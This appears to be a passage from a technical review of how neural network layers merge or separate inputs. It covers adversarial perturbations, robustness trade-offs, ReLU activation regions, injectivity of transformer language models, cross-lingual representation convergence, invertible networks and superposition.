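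Cross-entropy on class labels can't be the only cause. Feather and colleagues also tested networks trained without labels, which learn to give similar representations to different crops of the same image. Their late-layer metamers were mostly unrecognizable too.

### Small changes with large effects

Adversarial examples are a case of unwanted separation, because two inputs that look the same to a person end up far apart in the network. The usual search looks for a change in the predicted label. Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, searched for a change in an internal representation instead. They combined the two searches by looking for an image x′ that makes

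‖f(x′) − f(t)‖²

as small as possible, while no pixel differs from the original image x by more than ε. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, gives their objective in this form.

Researchers made changes to an image x that were too small to notice, producing an image x′ whose internal representation closely resembled that of a different natural image, t. The layers that produced this representation had moved x′ away from x, which looks the same, and close to t, which looks different. Images reconstructed from the manipulated representations resembled t.

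Altering an image only to change the label a network assigns it also affects the network's internal representation of the image. *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples* (2017) measured how far the representations of adversarial images were from those of real images in the original and target classes. Many had moved far from the original class, and most were unusually close to the target class.

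A change can be tiny in every pixel and still have a large effect, because a unit adds up the effects of all pixels. Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels and a unit's weights are all 0.01 or −0.01. Changing each pixel by 0.01, up or down at random, typically changes the unit's value by about 0.01, because most of the effects cancel. If every change has the same sign as its weight, the unit's value rises by 1, which is 100 times as much. Later layers can increase this ratio if they amplify the chosen difference more than a random one.

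However, the chosen change in this example and the unit's weight vector both have a total length of 1, so the unit doesn't stretch the distance. The change has a large effect compared with a random change of the same length, and this comparison is a better test of unusual sensitivity than the change per pixel.

One possible source of such sensitivity is *superposition*, where a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, so their directions can't all be perpendicular. For example, if three features have directions 120 degrees apart in a plane, moving 0.2 in the direction opposite the first raises the other two by 0.1 each. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) used this overlap to predict the most effective change in a toy classifier. The changes found by a search matched the predicted direction much better than random directions did,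 both in a linear version and in one with a ReLU at the output.

### When robustness conflicts with sensitivity

Making a network ignore small changes can cause it to ignore changes that matter. Suppose the correct label of a number is its sign, and we require a classifier to give every input within 0.4 of a data point the same label as that point. If 0.3 is a data point, the classifier has to label −0.1 as positive, which is wrong. If −0.3 is also a data point, the classifier has to label −0.1 as negative too, which is impossible. A limit of 0.2 avoids this conflict.

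In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) demonstrated the problem on MNIST, whose pixel values range from 0 to 1. They tried to turn each of 100 test images into a different digit without changing any pixel by more than a fixed limit, and had people judge the results.

| Limit per pixel | Method | Images that people relabelled |
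|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | algorithm | 21% |
| 0.3 | by hand | 26% |
| 0.4 | algorithm | 37% |
| 0.4 | by hand | 88% |

They then tested a classifier with a mathematical guarantee. For 87% of the original test images, its label was correct and would stay the same if each pixel changed by up to 0.4. The classifier agreed with people on 60% of the images altered by the algorithm and 12% of those altered by hand. The guarantee caused many of these errors because it forced the classifier to keep the original label when people saw a new digit.

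This conflict wouldn't be visible from the data set alone. Two MNIST images of different digits usually have at least one pixel that is nearly black in one and nearly white in the other. With a limit of 0.4, the ranges of allowed changes around the two images therefore don't overlap, and a classifier can satisfy the requirement for both. But as an image is altered, people may see a new digit long before the image matches any real example of that digit.

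A smaller limit doesn't fully solve the problem, because the classifier may then react to larger changes that leave the meaning intact. Tramèr and colleagues trace the conflict to measuring similarity by pixel distance. A distance that always placed images of the same class closer together than images of different classes would avoid the conflict. But finding one is as hard as the classification task, because with such a distance, copying the label of the nearest example would always give the right answer.

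The metamer experiments seem to suggest the opposite. Feather and colleagues found that *adversarial training*, which trains a network on adversarial examples with their correct labels, made late-layer metamers easier for people to recognize. Training with random changes of the same size did not. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) likewise found that they could approximately recover inputs from the representations of adversarially trained networks.

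These results are compatible because the experiments test different distances. Tramèr and colleagues looked for meaningful changes within a large limit of 0.4 per pixel, while metamers can be arbitrarily far from their targets. Feather and colleagues measured robustness with limits that included 4/255 per pixel, about 25 times smaller. A network can be robust to changes that small and still distinguish a photograph from noise.

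Robustness itself may not make metamers recognizable. Among 25 adversarially trained image networks, Feather and colleagues found no significant correlation between robustness and recognizability (0.31, p = 0.099). They also compared two equally robust modified versions of AlexNet. Metamers were much more recognizable for the version that filters out fine detail before each reduction in resolution, which keeps that detail from turning into false coarse patterns.

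### Do adversarial changes cross more boundaries?

Black and colleagues asked whether adversarial changes work by crossing many region boundaries, but left the question open. In principle, an adversarial change doesn't need to cross any. The linear toy classifier has no region boundaries, and the small network moves the inputs 1.0 and 1.1 apart within a single region.

Recent evidence is indirect and mixed. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026) notes that a single-step search using only the slope at the starting input works well on ReLU networks. This suggests that the slope often changes little during the step, although the input could still cross many boundaries that hardly affect the slope. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) found that the border between classes was only slightly curved at the scale of standard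 adversarial changes. But optimized changes were more effective than simpler ones equally well aligned with the best direction, so the optimized changes also exploited some nonlinear structure.

*Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why* (2024) estimates how many boundaries pass near an input by placing a small frame of points around it and counting the units that are on for some of these points and off for others. It uses this count as a measure of *local complexity*, and reports that networks often become robust late in training, as boundaries move away from the data.

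*Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues, 2026) links this movement to a few entries of the representation that grow far larger than the rest. Suppose a unit computes 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂ before its ReLU. At (1, −0.7), its value is 0.04, so a small change can turn it off. If x₁ is 100 instead, the value is about 59, and turning the unit off takes a much larger change. When such an entry is nearly the same for all inputs, it acts like a bias, keeping the unit from switching without changing the distances between inputs.

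To test this explanation, they set the largest entries to zero in trained networks and compared the effect with that of zeroing the same number of random entries. The table shows the results for a small image classifier and a small text model. Consistency is the share of predictions that stayed the same under an adversarial change.

| Network | Entries set to zero | Accuracy | Consistency | Local complexity |
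|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | none | 71.9% | 39.8% | 47.6 |
| | 4 largest | 59.4% | 21.9% | 62.0 |
| | 4 random | 71.7% | 38.8% | 47.2 |
| Text model | none | 63.5% | 59.4% | 11.7 |
| | 4 largest | 26.0% | 2.0% | 43.1 |
| | 4 random | 63.7% | 57.3% | 11.6 |

Removing the largest entries brought boundaries closer and made predictions less stable. But it also reduced accuracy, while removing random entries did not, so some of the instability may come from general damage to the network. A better control would remove other entries that reduce accuracy by the same amount.

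Another possibility is that robust networks are flatter around the data. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) connects low local complexity with small slopes, which limit how far a small change in the input can move the output. Having few boundaries could then be a sign of robustness without causing it.

None of these experiments counted the boundaries that an adversarial change crosses. A direct test would count them along the segment from the original input to the altered one and compare the result with counts for random changes of the same length. A higher count for adversarial changes wouldn't prove that the crossings cause the separation, because a change that early layers stretch strongly crosses more boundaries in later layers for that reason alone. The comparison should therefore divide each layer's count by the distance between the representations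 that enter it, as with boundary density.

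## Transformers and language models

Most large language models are *transformers*, whose layers are not piecewise affine. A transformer splits its input text, the *prompt*, into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and keeps one vector for each token. Each layer updates these vectors in two steps, which *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, writes as

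x_mid = x + attention(x)

x_next = x_mid + feedforward(x_mid).

The attention block adds information from other tokens. The feed-forward block is a small network that processes each token's vector separately. Both blocks only add to the vectors, and researchers call the running total the *residual stream*. In the models discussed here, a token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last token's vector can depend on the whole prompt. The model uses this vector to predict the next token. Below, a prompt's representation at a layer means this last vector.

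### Soft regions and attention

For *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) looked up the activation functions of 18 widely used language models and found that all were smooth. A typical example is SiLU(u) = uσ(u), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)) rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Unlike ReLU, SiLU has no abrupt change in slope at zero. It maps 3 to 2.86 and −1 to −0.27.

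Balestriero and Baraniuk extended their spline account to such functions in *From Hard to Soft* (2018). As Black and colleagues summarize it, the activation pattern becomes a list of probabilities instead of ones and zeros. The layer then applies an average of all the regions' affine maps, weighted by the probability that the input belongs to each region. A single SiLU unit has two maps, u (on) and 0 (off), and its probability of being on is σ(u), which is 0.95 at u = 3 and 0.5 at u = 0.

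Large weights make these soft regions almost hard. If u = 20x − 20, as in the small network's second layer, the probability rises from 1% to 99% between x = 0.77 and x = 1.23. With weights ten times as large, it makes the same rise between 0.977 and 1.023.

The probabilities change with the input, so the averaged map isn't affine. As a result, SiLU's slope can reach 1.1, which lets it move inputs slightly apart, as ReLU can't. SiLU also merges isolated pairs of inputs instead of the whole intervals that ReLU merges. For example, −1 and about −1.6 both give about −0.27. Many models also multiply the activation function's output by a second affine function of the same input. Even with ReLU, the product can be curved within a region. For example, (x + 1)ReLU(x) is x² + x for positive x.

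The affine description fits attention even less well. Attention computes a score for each pair of tokens from the product of their vectors, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and uses them to average vectors computed from the tokens. Activations at different positions therefore multiply each other, which Black and colleagues list as an open problem for their approach.

Attention alone can move nearby inputs apart and bring distant ones together, without any unit switching on or off. Suppose a token attends to two earlier tokens with values 10 and 0 and attention scores x and 0. The output is then 10σ(x), where σ is the logistic function. The inputs −1 and 1 map to 2.7 and 7.3, so the distance between them grows by a factor of 2.3, while 5 and 10 map to 9.93 and 10.00 and almost merge.

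In a transformer, distances can still be compared before and after each layer, but the rule that later layers can't separate merged inputs holds only if all the vectors those layers can use are the same for both inputs. If two prompts share only the last token's vector at some layer, attention can still bring in differences from earlier tokens.

### On/off patterns in GPT-2

Black and colleagues tested whether activation patterns reflect meaning in GPT-2 Small, an early language model with a smooth activation function. They took tokens from a large collection of texts and recorded which feed-forward units had positive values before the activation function. They then clustered the tokens by the Hamming distance between these patterns.

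Most clusters had a recognizable theme. In early layers, one cluster contained "http" and "https". In later layers, clusters contained different terms for groups of patients in medical trials, or references to spans of time. Others contained decimal points, or references to figures and tables. Clustering the activation vectors themselves gave similar results, including clusters for DNA sequences and particular emotional states.

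Black and colleagues call the success with patterns "mildly surprising", because a pattern omits the size of every activation. They attribute it to the number of on/off conditions, which together confine a vector to a small part of the space. But even in a random layer, vectors with similar directions get similar patterns. The clusters therefore show that tokens with related meanings have nearby vectors, but not that region boundaries separate the meanings. Clusters of a single repeated token could appear even in an untrained model, because every occurrence starts from the same vector.

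A second experiment weakened the case that meaning depends on regions alone. Black and colleagues used matrix factorization to describe the activations in layer 4 as sums of 64 fixed directions. The tokens whose vectors aligned best with a direction mostly shared one meaning, whereas a direction that crosses many regions should have several if meaning depended mainly on the region. The plots leave out weakly aligned tokens and the smallest clusters, so a direction could have other meanings among those tokens. Even so, the result suggests that some directions keep their meaning across all the regions of a layer.

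### Flat stretches and sharp transitions

Another kind of region appears when researchers gradually change one prompt's representation into another's. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) recorded the last token's vector after the first layer for two prompts, A and B. They then ran prompt A again, replaced this vector with a mixture of the two, and measured how far the final layer's vector moved from its original value. They repeated this for 50 mixtures, from all A to all B, and divided each distance by the distance for all B. If the output changed at a constant rate, this relative distance would rise from 0 to 1 with a slope of 1.

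One pair of prompts described a house at the end of a street and differed only in the last word, "very" or "in". Along the path between the two prompts' vectors, the output of Qwen2-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, hardly changed near either end and jumped in between. When the last words were "mist" and "dust", the output changed at a nearly constant rate. Janiak and colleagues conclude that the vectors for "very" and "in" lie in different *stable regions*, within which small changes to a vector barely affect the output, and that the vectors for "mist" and "dust" lie in the same region.

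Janiak and colleagues then tested 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token excerpts from English books in models with up to 7 billion parameters. The transitions were steeper in larger models and grew steeper with training, while the curves of untrained models were close to straight lines. Replacing the vector after the seventh layer of one model gave smoother curves that still had a clear jump. They saw similar behaviour in several other model families, but not in Gemma.

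The later layers therefore bring vectors on the same side of a transition together and move vectors on opposite sides apart, relative to the total change. In Qwen2-0.5B, hundreds or thousands of units in the last layer had different signs at the two ends of a path, although the output typically jumped only once. This count understates the number of switches because it leaves out units in other layers and units that switched back. A stable region therefore contains many activation patterns, and most of the switches must have had little effect on the output.

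The straight path between the two vectors explains little of the steepness. The midpoint between two perpendicular vectors of equal length is 29% shorter than either of them, whatever the dimension, although Janiak and colleagues argue that a line between vectors of equal length mostly stays near that length because the space has many dimensions. Normalizing the length makes the direction turn faster in the middle, but this gives a slope of only up to about 1.3. The steepest curves had slopes above 10, and the untrained models, which also normalize, had no comparable jump.

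It's less clear that stable regions correspond to the meaning of a prompt. Pairs of excerpts with a maximum slope below 1.2 consistently ended in the same token, such as "and" or "the", even when the texts were otherwise unrelated. Pairs with slopes above 10 ended in different tokens. After only one layer, a vector probably still depends mostly on its own token, so the same-token pairs may have had low slopes simply because they started close together, since any smooth function looks straight over a short enough path. The earlier tokens also always came from prompt A, so the experiment tested the effect of the last vector, not of the whole prompt.

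The model's next prediction may matter more than the meaning of the last word. The researchers' prompts ending in "her" and "him" led to different predictions ("mom" and a full stop), and the output jumped between them, even though the two words are closely related.

### Why different prompts almost surely stay distinct

These experiments show approximate convergence. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, there is zero probability that a transformer ever gives two different prompts exactly the same representation. The proof covers prompts up to a fixed length. It requires random initial weights from a continuous distribution, followed by a finite number of gradient descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1.

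The proof starts with two prompts and treats the squared distance between their representations as a function of the model's weights. Every part of the model must be *real-analytic*, meaning that it equals a power series near each point. The squared distance is then real-analytic too, so it is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. To rule out the first case, Nikolaou and colleagues construct weights that separate the prompts, for example by having attention copy the first token that differs. Random initial weights therefore have zero probability of giving both prompts the same representation. There are finitely many pairs of prompts, so this holds for all of them at once. A gradient descent step can't map a set of weights with positive volume into a set with no volume, so training doesn't make the representations of different prompts identical either.

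A single unit with weight w shows why smoothness matters. ReLU(wx) maps the inputs −1 and −2 to zero for every positive w, which is half of all possible weights. SiLU(wx) gives them the same output only when w is 0 or ln(1 + √2), about 0.88, and a random weight is almost surely neither.

The theorem doesn't make each layer injective in the sense used earlier for ReLU layers, which requires a layer to give different outputs for any two different vectors. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) draws the same distinction. Normalization and attention merge some inputs if the inputs can be any vectors, but a model can still be invertible on the restricted set of inputs it receives.

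von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, extends the result to every layer and to optimizers such as Adam, again assuming exact arithmetic and smooth updates. Clipping the weights or gradients and training with low-precision numbers fall outside the proof, although both are common. So do models with ReLU activations, at least formally.

The survey of 18 models also covers only the activation functions, not the theorem's other conditions. Several of the models, including Mixtral and DeepSeek-V3, are *mixture-of-experts* models, which send each token to a few of many feed-forward blocks. A small change in the weights can abruptly switch a token to different blocks, so these models are not real-analytic as a whole. The argument might still work for each possible choice of blocks, but the theorem doesn't cover mixture-of-experts models.

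### How large the gaps are

Two prompts can have zero probability of merging exactly and still end up very close together. To measure the gaps, Nikolaou and colleagues compared 100,000 prompts from web pages, encyclopedia articles, code and other texts, about 5 billion pairs in all, and found no collisions. The table shows the smallest distance between any two prompts.

| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
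|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |

All of these are far above the collision threshold of 0.000001. Nikolaou and colleagues also took the ten prompts with the closest representations and extended each with every possible token. This gave more than 343 billion pairs per model, and again none collided.

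They interpret the growing distances as a sign that deeper layers sharpen the distinctions between prompts, but this can't be determined from the distances without a reference scale. Von Strauss found similar growth in Llama and Qwen models and attributed it to the vectors getting longer. The smallest distances stayed roughly constant when divided by a typical vector length at each layer.

The same problem affects the tests with low-precision weights. Nikolaou and colleagues write that low-precision weights more than doubled the minimum distance, but 4-bit weights increased it by a factor of only 1.8 in Llama and 1.5 in Mistral. Even a real increase could reflect a change of scale. Rounding the activations is a more direct test because it limits the values a representation can take. Von Strauss found no collisions with 8-bit activations but a modest number with 4-bit activations, mostly in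 deeper layers.

At any finite precision, some prompts must share a representation if prompts can be long enough. Qwen2-0.5B represents a prompt with 896 numbers. If each number has 16 bits, there are at most 2^14,336 possible representations. The model's vocabulary has 151,936 tokens, or about 17.2 bits per token, so there are about 2^14,631 prompts of 850 tokens. Some of these prompts must therefore share a representation, though nearly all of the prompts are meaningless strings that no one would enter.

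Transformers can also bring the representations of long, repetitive prompts very close together. *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (Barbero, Banino and colleagues, 2024) proved that if two prompts are identical except that one repeats the last token once more, their representations become arbitrarily close as the prompts grow. The proof assumes that the effect of a token's position fades with distance.

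Averaging over many tokens is a simple way to see why this happens. Suppose attention takes a plain average over a row of ones followed by either one zero or two. With ten ones, the averages are 0.91 and 0.83. With 2,000 ones, they are 0.9995 and 0.9990, which both round to 1 in bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format. Barbero and colleagues found a related failure in Gemini 1.5, a 2024 model. When asked for the last element of a long row of ones ending in a zero, the model began to answer "one" at around 300 elements. A hint to check carefully improved the results considerably, so the zero had not simply disappeared from the model.

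von Strauss likewise found that longer prompts allow smaller gaps. He divided the distance between two representations by the number of tokens that differ and looked at the pairs with the lowest values. These values fell as the prompts became longer.

Nikolaou and colleagues built an algorithm, SIPIT, that recovers a prompt exactly from the vectors of all its tokens. It goes through the positions in order and, at each one, tries possible tokens until the computed vector matches the observed one. It recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens from GPT-2 Small without an error. Recovering a whole prompt from its last vector alone is much harder, and they leave an efficient method for that to future work.

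### Equivalent content in different languages

In the examples that Nikolaou and colleagues inspected, the pairs of prompts that came closest to merging were nearly identical pieces of code, one of which had extra line breaks at the end. Prompts that mean the same thing are not necessarily the closest. Translations, for example, share few tokens, and they can come much closer together than unrelated sentences without being the closest pair in a large sample.

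*The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (2024) proposes that language models learn a shared space in which inputs with similar meanings are close together, even across languages or formats. It found that equivalent sentences in different languages have similar representations in the intermediate layers. Applying a model's final prediction step to an intermediate vector, a method known as the *logit lens*, often gives words in the language that dominated the training data, whatever the input language. Arithmetic expressions, images and audio showed similar effects in models that accept them.

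Similarity between the representations of translated sentences is limited evidence of shared structure, because all representations in a layer may share a large component. It has to be compared with the similarity between unrelated sentences. The paper's interventions provide stronger evidence. Changing the intermediate vectors in a direction derived from English text had the corresponding effect on inputs in other languages, so the later layers use the shared structure.

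The convergence is partly temporary. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), a review, describes a study of multilingual models in which the correlation between languages rose until about three quarters of the way through the layers and then fell. The later fall makes sense if a model has to continue the text in the right language.

This approximate convergence is compatible with the injectivity theorem. Suppose a middle layer represents an English sentence as (10, 0.1), its French translation as (10, −0.1) and an unrelated English sentence as (−10, 0.1). The translations are 0.2 apart and the English sentences are 20 apart, so the translations have nearly converged relative to the distance between unrelated sentences. All three vectors still differ, and the theorem requires only that. A later layer could multiply the second entry by 100 and make the two languages as distinct as the two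 meanings. Attention could also recover the language from earlier tokens.

Even prompts that require the same answer keep separate representations. Nikolaou and colleagues placed 10,000 random excerpts before an unfinished sentence about a quick brown fox, so that the next word was always "dog". The smallest distance between any two prompts' last-layer representations was 6.2 in Llama-3.1-8B and 3.5 in Mistral-7B. No two prompts in the sample merged exactly, but measuring how strongly they converged would require comparing these distances with typical ones for prompts that lead to different words.

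### Dimension and usefulness across the layers

In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) found a distinct phase of high intrinsic dimension in the middle layers of five language models, using three collections of text. Bringing translations together might instead be expected to reduce the number of dimensions the representations occupy. In this high-dimensional phase, the representations first became useful for other language tasks, and one model's representations could predict another's. Models in which the phase began earlier were also better at predicting text.

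Representations can converge and still have high dimension because the two properties concern different variations in the input. For example, a layer can shrink the one direction that distinguishes French from English while spreading different meanings over ten new directions. Translations then move closer together, while the dimension measured across many texts rises.

The choice of inputs can even reverse how dimension changes with depth. For each of 100 prompts, Nikolaou and colleagues measured the dimension of GPT-2 Small's representations of 1,000 one-token continuations. The dimension fell from 20.8 in the first layer to 15.6 in the eleventh, then rose slightly to 16.4 in the twelfth and last. Continuations of the same prompt differ only in their final token, so their dimension need not change across layers as it does for a varied collection of texts. The smallest distance between continuations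 rose from 1.9 to 4.6 over the same layers. Nikolaou and colleagues suggest that lower-dimensional representations are better separated, but both quantities change with depth, and the distances again lack a reference scale.

Usefulness for other tasks also often peaks before the last layer. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) compared layers on 32 tasks that use a vector to represent a text, and found that intermediate layers consistently provided better features than the last one. The pattern appeared in transformers and in *state-space models*, which process text without attention. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* adds that the measures of representation quality in *Layer by Layer*, such as how little a vector changes when the input is slightly altered, peaked at the same layers as task performance.

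The last layer's results may be weaker only because the last layers have shrunk the differences that a simple classifier needs, relative to those that matter for predicting the next token. As with the tunnel in image classifiers, weaker results don't mean that the layer has merged the texts.

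## What the two effects say about the work of intermediate layers

Distances show what a layer does to pairs of inputs. Researchers often go further and infer from them what intermediate layers contribute to the task, whether classification requires a network to discard information, and which parts of a network to use when explaining it.

### Replacing similarity of input

Inputs with different labels are often closer together than inputs with the same label, but a good classifier has to give outputs that are closer together when the labels match. The layers in between must therefore change which inputs are close together. Every intermediate layer may contribute by replacing some of the similarity between the raw inputs with similarity relevant to the task, but this doesn't follow from the overall change.

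The two effects across a whole network don't show how much each layer contributes, because a few layers could produce nearly all of the change. In the networks that Shi and colleagues trained with strong nonlinearity and little noise, the last layers contributed the most. Each layer therefore has to be measured separately, against a suitable control and on a stated scale.

An untrained network shows how much inputs converge without learning, but it is a limited control because training changes the sizes of weights whatever the data contain. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* used a network trained on randomly permuted labels, which goes through the same training without learning the true classes. In the paper's narrow network, grouping regions with similar matrices increased the drop in information about the true classes from 0.54 to 0.73 bits, so the grouped measure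 was more sensitive to what the network had learned.

The inputs should also be new to the network, because convergence on training data can reflect memorization. A large enough network can memorize random labels, and it then produces similar outputs for training inputs that have only their label in common.

Even convergence that passes these tests may not affect the output. Suppose a layer represents the inputs 1.5 and −1.5 as (1.5, 0) and (0, 1.5), and the output depends only on the sum of the two entries. The next layer could move these points to (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1), which are a third as far apart. A scatter ratio might fall considerably, but both sums would still be 1.5, so the output would not change.

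Researchers could test whether the convergence matters by taking a difference that a layer has shrunk, restoring it to its earlier size relative to the typical distance, and running the remaining layers. If the convergence matters, predictions should get worse, and by more than after an equally large change along a difference that the layer left unchanged. This comparison is needed because any large change may push a vector outside the range that later layers normally receive. Replacing the whole vector with another input's vector would be uninformative in a simple feed-forward network, because the network would then produce the other input's output.

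Existing experiments meet only some of these requirements. He and Su's law of equal steps has a clear scale, but it describes training data and involves no intervention. Keup and Helias silenced units and compared trained networks with random ones, but they trained on the complete set of poker hands, so they had no new inputs to test on. The interventions on multilingual language models are good evidence that later layers use a structure shared between languages, but not that those layers need translations to be close together.

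The inference would fail for a given layer if new inputs of the same class came no closer together, relative to the typical distance, than in a network trained on shuffled labels. It would also fail if restoring the lost differences did not change the predictions.

### Discarding irrelevant differences

A photograph contains far more information than its label, but a classifier's layers don't have to discard the rest to label it correctly. Irrelevant differences in lighting, background and position must have no effect on the final label, but they could survive in every hidden layer. Researchers had difficulty reconstructing images from the late layers of standard classifiers, which seemed to confirm that the layers must discard these differences.

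Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon (2018), in *i-RevNet*, built a classifier in which they do survive. It splits each representation into two halves, a and b, and each block computes

(a, b) → (b, a + F(b)),

where F is a small convolutional network with ReLUs. To reverse the step, one reads b from the first half of the result, computes F(b) and subtracts it from the second half.

F can merge inputs without the block losing information. If F(b) = |b|, the block maps (1, −3) to (−3, 4) and (1, 3) to (3, 4). The second entries are equal, but the first entries still differ. When the network reduces an image's resolution, it moves neighbouring pixels into separate channels instead of discarding or averaging them.

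Only the final stage loses information. It averages each channel over all positions, applies a ReLU and computes the scores for 1,000 classes. In the version that keeps the number of dimensions constant, averaging reduces 150,528 numbers to 3,072. The following table compares two versions of i-RevNet with a standard residual network and with RevNet, an earlier design that is only partly reversible.

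| Network | Invertible before the final stage | Error on ImageNet | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual network | no | 24.7% | 26 million |
| RevNet | no | 25.2% | 28 million |
| i-RevNet with extra dimensions | yes | 24.7% | 181 million |
| i-RevNet with constant dimensions | yes | 26.7% | 29 million |

Good classification therefore doesn't require exact merging in the hidden layers. Merging may still be useful, because the invertible network needed seven times as many parameters to match the residual network. At a similar size, its error was two percentage points higher. Jacobsen and colleagues expect that better training settings could reduce this gap, since they tried only a few.

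The differences survive in a computer's rounded arithmetic as well as in exact arithmetic. When the researchers ran the network backwards, they recovered ImageNet images with an average relative error of about three millionths.

A defender of the original idea can reply that a network doesn't have to erase a difference to make it unimportant. i-RevNet supports this reply. For a typical image, Jacobsen and colleagues computed the singular values of the matrix that describes the network's response to small changes. The largest 1,000 account for 80% of the sum of squares, the largest 10,000 for 97%, and the remaining 140,000 or so for 3%. In root-mean-square terms, the network therefore stretches a change along one of these weak directions about 60 times less than along one of the strongest 1,000. The differences remain recoverable, but most are comparatively small.

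Jacobsen and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on each layer's representations of 100 ImageNet classes. Both a linear classifier and one that copies the label of the nearest example improved steadily with depth, much as in a standard residual network. At the last layer, 200 principal directions were enough for nearly full accuracy.

The improvement with depth is weaker evidence of convergence than it appears, because the classifiers for later layers received far more numbers as input. Before training the classifiers, the researchers averaged each channel over all positions, which left 12 numbers near the input of the constant-dimension network and 3,072 at its end. Running the same test on an untrained network of the same shape would show how much of the improvement comes from this difference alone.

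If "discard" means mapping different inputs to the same output, i-RevNet is a counterexample to the claim that networks discard information. But it does discard information in the weaker sense of shrinking some differences between inputs relative to those that determine the label. Even this gradual shrinking isn't necessary in principle. The units ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) fold a line into a right angle, which makes an inner class linearly separable from an outer one without changing distances along either arm.

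Some distortion is unavoidable when an invertible network has as many outputs as inputs. If such a network preserved all small distances, it could only rotate, reflect or shift its inputs, and none of these makes classes linearly separable if they weren't already. A network with spare dimensions, however, could fold the data and still preserve small distances along it. An accurate ImageNet classifier that kept irrelevant differences at full relative size until its final stage would count against the weaker claim. A consistent loss of accuracy when researchers prevented networks from shrinking these differences would support it.

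### The case for groups of regions

To explain a network, researchers must divide it into parts. Single units are often unsuitable because they are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to unrelated things. One unit in InceptionV1, for example, responds to both dogs' noses and metal poles. Researchers usually turn instead to directions in the space of representations, treating each feature as a direction and the length of the vector along it as the feature's strength. Black and colleagues propose using groups of neighbouring regions as the parts.

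Their argument begins with the effect of scaling a vector. In a purely linear network, doubling a vector only doubles its effect. With ReLUs, lengthening a vector can switch units on or off, so vectors with the same direction but different lengths can produce different directions in a later layer. In the small network from the first section, the inputs 0.5 and 3 both point in the positive direction, but the outputs are 0 and 40. Within a single region, only one affine map applies, so describing the network by regions is equivalent to describing it by directions.

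A network that needs to treat two inputs alike can send them to neighbouring regions, because neighbouring regions usually have similar maps. Black and colleagues therefore suggest that a feature is a group of nearby regions with similar maps. The best argument for this view is that it describes exactly what a ReLU network computes, including the effects of scale that a list of directions omits.

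However, similarity between neighbours doesn't guarantee similarity across a group. If crossing each boundary changes the matrix by 1% of its size, crossing 100 boundaries can change it by about 10% when the changes are unrelated and by 100% when they are all in the same direction.

The grouping experiments in *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* suggest that similar maps become harder to find as networks receive more complex inputs. In networks given only two or three numbers per MNIST image, many regions already merged at a tolerance of 0.1. With 15 or 20 numbers per image, hardly any merged until the tolerance reached 0.2 to 0.3. (In the first layer, no regions can merge at any tolerance, because the method only groups regions where the same units of the measured layer are on.)

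The number of regions can also grow exponentially with the number of units, and a list of regions doesn't show how features combine. Suppose an object can have ten colours and ten shapes. Twenty directions, one for each colour and one for each shape, can describe all 100 combinations. A list of 100 separate regions wouldn't show that red squares and red circles share a colour. Black and colleagues acknowledge they don't know how to split region descriptions into features that people can understand separately.

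Their measurements provide only modest support. The difference in boundary density between classes was small, scaling an activation vector often changed the predicted class where boundaries were sparse, and some directions in GPT-2 kept their meaning across regions. They are "not sure" whether the gains outweigh the drawbacks.

### Superposition and interference

In the rival account, directions are still the basic parts and the ReLU has a narrower role. The account starts from superposition, where a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features' directions overlap. An active feature then affects the values read out for other features. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) calls this *interference*.

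In the earlier example, three features have directions 120 degrees apart in a plane, each of length one. The layer adds the directions of the active features, and a ReLU unit for each feature measures how far the sum extends in that feature's direction.

| Active features | Readings before the ReLU | Readings after the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| the first | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| the first and second | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
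| all three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one feature is active, all interference is negative, and the ReLU removes it without changing the active feature's reading. When several are active, the readings shrink, and when all three are, the vector is the same as when none are.

Positive interference is more harmful than negative interference because it can make an absent feature seem present, as *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) explains. If two directions are 60 degrees apart, one active feature gives a reading of 0.5 for the other. A bias of −0.5 removes this false reading, but it also lowers the active feature's own reading from 1 to 0.5.

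If interference is usually small enough for the ReLU to set to zero, most region boundaries only mark where the ReLU removes noise. Researchers could then explain a layer with one list of directions that is valid for all inputs, instead of a list of regions. This is the strongest reason for preferring directions, because it accounts for the nonlinearity and still allows a short description.

Black and colleagues reply that each combination of features interferes differently, so even with a complete list of directions, it can be hard to predict which units will switch on unless you run the network. They accept that directions would be enough if interference were always negligible on realistic inputs.

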